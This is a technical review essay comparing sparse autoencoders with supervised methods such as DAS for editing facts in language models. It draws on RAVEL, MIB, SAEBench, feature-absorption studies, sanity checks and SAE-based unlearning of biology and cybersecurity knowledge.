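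The 47% figure is an estimate from the neuron results. Across both edits and both layers, the neuron mask's continent accuracy was between 46% and 49%, while its country accuracy was at least 96%. These scores would be expected if the mask had not separated country from continent at all. This explanation is an interpretation of the published numbers that Chaudhary and Geiger do not offer. They take the neuron score as a sign that single neurons mix the two facts and that a rotation is needed to separate them, which is compatible with this interpretation.

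The accuracies are better evidence for this reading than the share of neurons swapped, which would not be enough by itself. DAS swapped 76% of its rotated coordinates for the country edit and 21% for the continent edit, yet it still separated the two facts. Many of its coordinates may carry neither fact, so swapping them would have no effect.

Chaudhary and Geiger also plot an empty intervention, a baseline that leaves the model unchanged. By the definition of the score, this baseline should get a little above 50 on the country edit, because few pairs of cities share a country, and about 73 on the continent edit, if the estimate above is right. OpenAI's SAE scored 73 on the continent edit, so it did no better than leaving the model alone. On the country edit, it kept the continent right 51% of the time, compared with 46% for neurons, which is at most a slight sign of separation. At layer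 5, it gained four points on the continent but lost nine on the country.

Matching the neuron baseline is therefore a very low bar, and the result for the best SAE is worse than its score suggests.

### Knowledge lost before the edit

The other SAEs did worse than these simple strategies, and much of the reason may lie in their reconstructions. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation at the city's name with the SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, and asked the model the same questions. At layer 1, the model still answered this many correctly:

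| SAE | Countries (%) | Continents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 | 95 |
| Bloom | 56 | 47 |
| Apollo, e2e | 67 | 35 |
| Apollo, e2e+ds | 1 | 0 |

Templeton and colleagues added the reconstruction error back after their edits, but Chaudhary and Geiger describe no such step. Without it, a fact lost in the SAE's reconstruction counts as a failed edit. With the Bloom SAE, the model named the right continent in 47% of cases before any swap and 36% after a country edit, so the reconstruction caused more of the errors than the swap did. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the SAE's features separate country from continent.

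Adding the error back would have preserved more knowledge. But the error comes from the base prompt, so any information about France in it would have remained after the swap and worked against the change to Japan.

The e2e+ds SAE supposedly leaves the model with almost no knowledge of cities at layer 1, yet edits through the same SAE reach 86% and 82% accuracy on countries. Either one measurement is wrong or the researchers made them under different conditions. At layer 5, the two Apollo SAEs preserve between 61% and 84% of the answers but still have the lowest scores.

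OpenAI's SAE is the most informative case because its reconstruction preserves the facts about cities well, yet its features do not separate those facts from one another.

### Larger models and a shared benchmark

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and 40 cities are not many. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which a large group including Geiger released in 2025, repeats the comparison on a larger scale. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are RAVEL, arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question and working out who receives an object in a sentence. One part of MIB evaluates methods for finding the circuits behind a behaviour. The other evaluates methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as a city's country, and uses interchange interventions to test the results.

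The RAVEL part has 100,000 training examples and uses the country, continent and language of cities. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the original results alongside those of later entries. The scores below are percentages of correct answers at each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
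|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation swapped | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| DAS with an added non-linear step | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Among the original methods, DAS is best in every column. SAE features score one point higher than neurons in two columns and two to nine points lower in the other four. For the country in Gemma-2 and the language in Llama-3.1, SAE features do no better than swapping the whole activation. The negative result for SAEs therefore holds in models up to about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small.

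However, the advantage of DAS is much smaller here. For the country in Gemma-2, it beats neurons by only two points, and its score of 67 is well below the 94 in GPT-2 small. Half of the test questions are about the edited attribute, so an edit that always changes the answer, or never does, can get about half of all the questions right.

The ranking also varies by task. For the variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition, the best scores in Gemma-2 are 44% for SAE features, 43% for neurons and 35% for DAS. In Llama-3.1, DAS scores highest on the same variable at 65%, followed by neurons at 58% and SAE features at 55%.

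SAE features have matched supervised ones at steering a model on a different task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* reports this result and argues that Makelov and colleagues had not tried to get the best performance out of SAEs in their earlier tests. But the two names in such a sentence can vary independently, while a city's country and continent cannot, so the task may be easier for an SAE.

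Later entries to MIB have improved on the original scores. The last row of the table comes from a team that added a non-linear function to DAS during training and scored 6 to 15 points higher than DAS on Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible method can construct a variable that the model doesn't use. They ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods have found variables the model does use.

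*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an unsupervised method that models activations through their local geometry instead of a single set of global directions. With a mask over its components, the method consistently outperforms the other unsupervised methods and is often competitive with supervised ones. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method that trails DAS in all six RAVEL comparisons but beats the other published methods in five. Some newer SAEs have also improved their RAVEL scores, which is relevant to the case for better dictionaries.

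### What DAS proves about the model

In GPT-2 small, DAS scored around 95% in the first seven layers, so there are linear subspaces that allow someone to change a city's country or continent and preserve the other. The SAEs therefore didn't do worse because the two facts were inseparable in the model's activations. As Chaudhary and Geiger point out, an SAE whose features spanned these subspaces could do as well as DAS.

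It is less certain how general these subspaces are. The test swaps involved the same 40 cities as the training swaps, and activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, which leaves a lot of room to fit 40 cities. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on cities outside the training set, and subspaces from its early layers did not generalize to them. Separation improved in later layers and was best at layer 16 of 32, but even there the country subspace changed the country in 66% of cases and preserved the other attributes in 83%. DAS may therefore have found a way to separate the attributes of these 40 cities in GPT-2 small without finding a general representation of countries.

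The success of DAS also does not imply that an unsupervised method should find the same subspaces. DAS learns from examples that specify which answer should change and which should stay. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations while keeping feature activity low, which can favour encoding a city's country and continent together.

The SAE loss can favor features that combine country and continent. Suppose the model represents Paris as the sum of a France direction and a Europe direction, each of length one and at right angles to the other. With separate features for France and Europe, the sparsity penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.4λ. Since French cities are also European, the merged feature reconstructs all of them equally well. An SAE trained on such activations would tend to learn one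 feature per country with the continent built in, and no mask over those features could change the country alone.

Real activations are messier than this example, and nobody has shown that this is what happened in OpenAI's SAE. But the example fits the SAE's results, since it reconstructed activations well and barely separated the attributes. Huang and colleagues likewise relate the low scores of unsupervised methods on RAVEL to an earlier finding that disentangled representations are hard to learn without supervision.

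## The case for training better dictionaries

One could blame both failures on the dictionaries. The researchers used SAEs available in 2024, most of them designed for accurate reconstruction from few active features. That aim can favour merged features, as the Paris example showed, so an SAE trained differently might represent a city's country and continent with separate features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) argues that the known faults of large SAEs are "not fundamental limitations, but rather artifacts of myopic training objectives".

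### One concept in several features

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary may have a feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with two features for words that start with L, one for lower-case "l" (feature 7112) and one for capital "L" (feature 7657).

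This matters little to someone who only wants to read the features, since both are easy to recognise. But editing feature 7112 alone leaves every capitalised word untouched. The editor has to find all the pieces without knowing how many there are, and the usual limit of 10 or 20 features in unlearning tests may be too low. The pieces also overlap in meaning. The decoder direction for commas includes the general direction for punctuation, because every comma is a punctuation mark, so ablating the comma feature also removes some of the general concept.

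### The S feature that misses "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to cover a concept but doesn't activate on some examples, because more specific features activate instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always clear. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise words that start with S, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe.

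In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the best match for S was feature 6510. It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 is active on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of that of 6510. But it is about five times as active as 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the model's activation.

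Ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. So in this dictionary, the information that "short" starts with S is in a feature that anyone would label "short".

The dictionary has the same layer, size and L0 as the one in the main biology test. If it also had a feature labelled "viruses" that was inactive on "influenza" because influenza had its own feature, ablating "viruses" would do nothing at that word. Clamping only where a feature is active, as Farrell and colleagues did, would skip the word too. Ablating "influenza" would remove the information that influenza is a virus along with everything else in the feature. Neither problem would be apparent from the labels, because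 people write them from passages where a feature is active, and absorption shows up where it is inactive.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The SAE now had one feature for "0 but not 1" and another whose direction was the sum of features 0 and 1. When both occur, the SAE therefore activates one feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty without any loss of accuracy.

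"A Is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Its count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept. But the paper measured absorption only for first letters, so its results don't show how often absorption happens with dangerous biology.

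### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, to prevent both problems. The features have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. So must the next larger group, which contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the main experiment the groups had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

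loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features alone. The formula omits a small extra term that SAEs of this type commonly have. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens and sets the others to zero.

A simplified case shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of an S direction and a word direction, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The S feature is in the smallest group, and the "short" feature is in a later one.

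| | S feature active on "short" | S feature silent, S absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the smallest group | 1 | 2 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |

A standard SAE has no smallest group, so only the last two rows count, and absorption gives the same accuracy with one fewer active feature. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first row also counts, and the error in that row doubles when the S feature is inactive.

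This protection against absorption should be weaker for rare subjects. The smallest group will mostly hold concepts that help reconstruct a lot of text, such as first letters. If "viruses" and "influenza" both fall in the last group, no smaller group has to represent viruses without the influenza feature, so training again doesn't penalize absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter, while the ordinary one needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design still does not guarantee the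 same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

### Eight measures of a dictionary

Less absorption is only useful for control if edits improve too. SAEBench allows a broader comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs of SAE on the same text, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and a wide range of sparsity. They tested each one in eight ways:

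| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's description which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a profession or positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How far the first-letter features miss words that they should cover |
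| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact about a city or Nobel laureate and preserves the others |
| Unlearning | How far clamping lowers the biology score at almost no cost to other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the features for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept |

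For spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then ablate the features most closely tied to gender, typically 20 of them, and test the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

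where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means that the ablation repaired the classifier completely.

Karvonen and colleagues use ablation here because it is a stricter test than clamping. Clamping can change a model's behaviour by pushing hard on a few features, even when the concept is spread over many. Ablation sets features to zero, which removes the concept only if the editor has found all the features that carry it. However, the two ablation measures record only the effect on small classifiers that read the SAE's output, and the language model never runs on the edited activation. Only RAVEL and unlearning test whether an edit changes the model's answers.

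The Matryoshka design was best or nearly best on five measures in the usual range of sparsity: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two ablation measures. Its lead was clearest in dictionaries with 65,000 features, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it may shrink or vanish in smaller ones. The design was often not the best when more than 200 features were active per token. Its advantage in spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

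As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka generally improved. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which go up to a million features, also had more absorption and lower scores on both ablation measures at larger sizes. Increasing the size of 2024-style dictionaries alone is therefore unlikely to help isolate broad concepts.

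Better reconstruction also did not predict a more useful dictionary, which supports the view that researchers had been optimising the wrong thing. At low L0, ordinary BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka came fifth of seven, but Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK on most concept-related measures. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything.

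The rankings also depend on training details. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, the old ReLU design had less absorption than its successors. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained the ReLU design, it had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from its many dead features, which are never active.

### The two measures closest to the failed tests

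The unlearning score follows the method of Farrell and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues test 16 settings for each SAE, combining two limits on how often a feature may be active on ordinary text, 10 or 20 clamped features, and four clamping strengths. They discard any setting that lowers accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects to 99% or less, and report the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Suppose one setting leaves 80% of the biology answers and 99.5% of the answers in the unrelated subjects correct, a second leaves 60% and 99.2%, and a third leaves 35% and 97%. The score comes from the second setting, because the third falls below the 99% cutoff.

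A fixed limit on side effects makes the comparison between SAEs fair, but choosing the best of 16 settings on the test questions themselves inflates every SAE's score. On this measure, the old ReLU design did about as well as the newer ones, and Matryoshka was not among the best performers. Layer had a surprisingly large effect. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the Gemma Scope features scored near zero regardless of dictionary size. So design advances since 2024 have not clearly helped with the task that Farrell and colleagues set.

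The results are more encouraging for changing facts separately. The benchmark's version of RAVEL uses Chaudhary and Geiger's learned mask on up to 500 entities for which Gemma-2-2B reliably recalls facts. Matryoshka scored highest among designs with 65,000 features and an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues plot its scores without giving exact figures. They obtained a supervised ceiling of 0.87 by learning a rotation and a mask together, as in DAS.

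For a rough comparison, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with about 74,000 features scored 0.72 in a later run with the same framework, at the same layer of the same model. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so this SAE got a little over halfway from there to the ceiling. Matryoshka SAEs score higher than this design but still below the supervised method. The supervised method also has many more parameters and trained for ten passes over the examples instead of two, so part of the gap may come from training effort.

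### When a larger dictionary does help

Hatua and colleagues reached a more favourable result on size. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so that no model could have known the facts beforehand. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and trained SAEs of the old ReLU design at every layer, with between 4,000 and 64,000 features. To make a model forget an author, they proceeded as follows:

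1. For every feature, subtract its average activation on the retain set from its average on text about that author.
2. Select between 50 and 500 features with the largest differences.
3. Scale these features down while the model runs. The feature most specific to the author keeps about 2% of its activation, and the least specific of those selected stays as it was.
4. Measure how much the model's loss rises on the forget set and on the retain set, and divide the first increase by the second.

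They call the resulting ratio selectivity. A selectivity of 1 means the edit harms both sets equally. They also took the features most specific to an author and measured overlap, the share of active ones that the two sets have in common.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K | Selectivity, 16K | Selectivity, 64K | Overlap, 4K | Overlap, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
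| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Bigger dictionaries made the edits more selective and reduced the overlap in the three larger models, but in GPT-2 Small they made the edits slightly less selective and the overlap almost complete. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a bigger dictionary helps only if the model itself keeps the relevant information in separable form.

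This looks like the opposite of SAEBench, where most designs isolated concepts less well as they grew, but the targets differ. Gender is a broad concept, and a larger dictionary may split it into pieces that a short list of features doesn't cover. A single author is a narrow target, and the same splitting can make that edit possible by producing a feature for the author. Hatua and colleagues also changed up to 500 features, which could cover more of the pieces. And they used ReLU SAEs, which were an exception in SAEBench, along with Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU SAEs got better at spurious correlation removal as they grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, although they still scored lowest of all designs.

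Part of the gain may come from editing a smaller share of the dictionary. Five hundred features are about 12% of the smallest dictionary and less than 1% of the largest, so the same number of edits may be a much blunter intervention in the smallest. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Small had the same proportions and did not improve.

Selectivity also doesn't measure how much the model forgot. A loss increase of 0.006 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set gives a ratio of 6, though the model would have forgotten almost nothing. Facts about invented people, added by brief fine-tuning, are probably easier to isolate than biology learned throughout training. Hatua and colleagues acknowledge that real unlearning requests have blurrier boundaries. They compared only methods that use an SAE, so their result supports choosing a larger dictionary over a smaller one but doesn't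 show whether either is better than fine-tuning.

### Do the scores measure learning?

The whole case rests on these scores, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. To help the SAEs, they matched the settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20.

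All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. TopK, which uses exactly the same number of features for every activation, recovered 43%. When every direction occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

The bias towards frequent directions is worrying for unlearning because knowledge about making a virus more transmissible is rare in ordinary text. However, the test is severe. It has 32 directions for every dimension, and they occur independently, so a Matryoshka SAE has no hierarchy to find. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with more realistic correlations, where TopK again matched the true directions best and Matryoshka came last. TopK's advantage did not carry over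 to a real language model, where partly random versions of it were also competitive.

The second half of the study used real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions. One keeps its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another keeps its encoder fixed at random values, so that random directions largely determine when each feature is active. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the results were:

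| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

The match on RAVEL is less damaging than it looks, because training can still shape the soft-frozen decoder enough that it is not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a truly fixed decoder, the RAVEL score drops to 0.55, slightly above the score of about 0.5 for doing nothing. In significance tests across all layers and models, the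 fully trained SAEs beat the handicapped ones at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

The frozen encoder's result is harder to dismiss, because its features respond to largely random patterns, yet it achieves nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing. With about 74,000 features available to the mask, some combination may work even if few of them represent anything. If so, a good RAVEL score is evidence that the dictionary allows the edit, but only weak evidence that its features match concepts in the model.

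At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained SAEs. Because none of them edited the facts much, we can't use these results to tell whether trained dictionaries work better than random ones. One possible reason for the weak edits is that the model has already moved the facts from the city's name to later tokens. Chanin and colleagues observed the same movement of first-letter information after layer 17 of this model.

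A different, earlier check by Karvonen and colleagues gives a partial answer. They trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the real model scored much higher on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, so these measures do depend on what a model has learned. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, on which the SAEs for the random model scored higher, though Karvonen and colleagues caution that this measure is not meant for comparing models.

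Korznikov and colleagues describe their study as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They propose that designers of new SAEs train the three handicapped versions alongside their own and report the difference in results. They did not make this comparison for Matryoshka on real activations, so we don't know how much of its lead would remain.

### Removing what earlier layers already contain

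Other designers have changed what the SAE has to reconstruct. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried over from earlier ones, so SAEs trained separately at several layers learn much of the same information again. If someone edits several layers at once, the duplicates can interact in unexpected ways. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, first fit a linear prediction of a later layer's activation from an earlier one. They then train the later SAE only on the part that the prediction misses:

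r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The matrix A and the vector c come from the fit. To rebuild the full activation, the method adds the prediction back.

In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the activations at several layers with reconstructions from these SAEs damaged text prediction about half as much as using reconstructions from ordinary ones. The results for edits were mixed. With the new design, targeted probe perturbation rose from 0.220 to 0.252 when Poduval and colleagues ablated a set number of features in each layer, but it did not improve when they spread one fixed total over all layers. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs were usually better at spurious correlation removal. With 160 active features and ablations in each layer, the new design scored −0.124 and the ordinary one −0.013, so both left the classifier worse than before. Poduval and colleagues did not run RAVEL or an unlearning test, so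 it remains untested whether the design would do better on cities or biology.

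## The case for choosing features by their effects

Another response to the failed tests is that the existing dictionaries are good enough but researchers used them badly. In the main biology test, Farrell and colleagues picked features by how often they were active on dangerous text, then clamped them wherever they were active, whatever the text was about. Other features from the same dictionary might do less damage, and so might the same features if the edit applied only to questions about dangerous biology.

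### Features that detect and features that promote

A feature can be active when a word appears in the text, or it can make the model more likely to write that word next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call the first kind input features and the second kind output features. To see which words a feature should promote, they use the logit lens. This method runs the feature's decoder direction through the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token. They treat the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's expected effect.

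Feature 9508, from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, activates strongly on the word "primary", and its top tokens are all variants of "primary". Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher. At high strength, it mostly repeated "school", as if "primary" had been inserted into the input as the previous word.

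Feature 8827, from layer 22, has "hair" and its variants as top tokens, but "hair" is not among the words that activate it most. At the right strength, it made the model write about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

People label features from the passages that activate them most, so someone looking for a "hair" feature would probably miss feature 8827, which may be active mainly on words that tend to come before "hair". Searching by activation finds features that detect the concept, but some of these have little influence on what the model writes. Ranking features by how often they are active on bioweapons papers has the same bias.

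### Scoring a feature by its output

The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among its 20 logit-lens tokens. It is 0.82 for the "primary" feature and 0 for the "hair" feature. The output score comes from an experiment on the model:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature by ten times the highest activation that any feature has on this prompt.
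3. Among the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens, find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. Call its rank r and its probability p.
4. Compute P = (1 − r/V) p, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and subtract the value of P without the edit.

A token with a poor rank also has a tiny probability, so the score is close to the probability of the best token in the list. The score is 0.81 for "hair" and 0.000005 for "primary". The method needs only one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

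Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that goes with the expected one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

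When the model was steered with these features, the expected tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. A cutoff of 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the count uses the same 20 expected tokens as the score, but it does show that an effect on one neutral prompt tends to carry over to other prompts.

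AxBench, a benchmark for steering on which SAEs had done poorly, is more independent. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the overall score combines the three. These are the results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
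| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result. But compared with their own rerun, the filter multiplied the score by only about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rerun scored higher than the original because it sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

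The filter also removes concepts from the evaluation, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. The scores for the other methods still cover the full set. The output score is therefore good at identifying features that won't work, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has only a poor feature. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects features that are more active on the task than on neutral prompts and that also change the model's next-token probabilities. Some features still didn't respond at the highest strength tested, from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best method, and that adding the other features that a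 concept is split across can help.

It is less clear whether better feature selection would have made the biology test succeed. The SAE for gemma-2-2b-it was at layer 3 of 26, where output scores are close to zero, so filtering by output score would have rejected most of its features. Yet clamping some of them did change the model's answers. A feature may contribute to an answer without promoting any particular word, and the output score would miss that contribution. Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on answers in gemma-2b-it, but this reduced side effects only slightly.

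### One feature with different effects

Choosing a feature by its effect on one prompt works only if the effect is similar on other prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They ablated a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the model's score for every token changed. This gave one vector per context, and they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. An average near 1 means the feature pushes the output in the same direction every time. They also checked for looser patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

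The analysis began with features that a learned mask had selected for changing a city's country. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these features had enough usable contexts, and only 25 of those had a single consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Most of the others had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns.

Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt were no more consistent, with 3 of 239 having a single direction. This is expected, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different tokens. These features still affect accuracy. On one such task, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine other similarly active features left it at about 94%.

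A test on one prompt may not predict a feature's effect, even if the feature is important. This is a problem for output scoring, though perhaps a smaller one in late layers, where less computation remains to change the effect. Hoang and colleagues removed features from a middle layer, whereas Arad and colleagues strongly amplified features. Strong amplification may have a more uniform effect than removal.

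### Editing only when the subject comes up

Several later methods try to fix the crude editing by first checking whether a text is about the forget topic. Khoriaty and colleagues proposed two forms of conditional clamping, Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp. Muhamed and colleagues developed dynamic guardrails. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, presented a method called ARIA. The table gives the share of forget questions that each model answered correctly:

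| Method | Model | Trigger | Edit | Before (%) | After (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp Prime | gemma-2-2b | One of 5 features passes a small threshold at a token | Sets that feature to −300 | 58.6 | 29.9 | 31.5 |
| Refusal Clamp | gemma-2-2b | One of 10 features passes 0.05 at a token | Sets a separate "refusal" feature to −500 | 58.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| Dynamic guardrails | gemma-2-2b-it | Any of 20 features is active on an unusually large share of tokens | Sets all 20 to −500 at every token | 100 | 29.6 | 50.0 |
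| ARIA | Gemma-3-1B-it | A classifier that reads SAE features passes a threshold | Replaces the answer with "I don't know." | 32.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 |

ARIA's questions are about cybersecurity and the others about biology. The guardrails start at 100% because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly.

Clamp Prime is a conditional clamp much like the original, but a feature must pass a small threshold to be clamped instead of just being above zero. It removed slightly more biology knowledge than RMU but did more damage elsewhere. On MMLU questions from a few subjects, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 55.2% with Clamp Prime and 53.5% with Refusal Clamp, but rose to 58.3% with RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one score, and the three methods practically tied, with 0.82 for Refusal Clamp, 0.81 for RMU and 0.80 for Clamp Prime.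 The comparison slightly favours clamping because the researchers chose features by contrasting dangerous biology with harmless biology but trained RMU with Wikipedia as the retain set. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their results on subjects close to biology.

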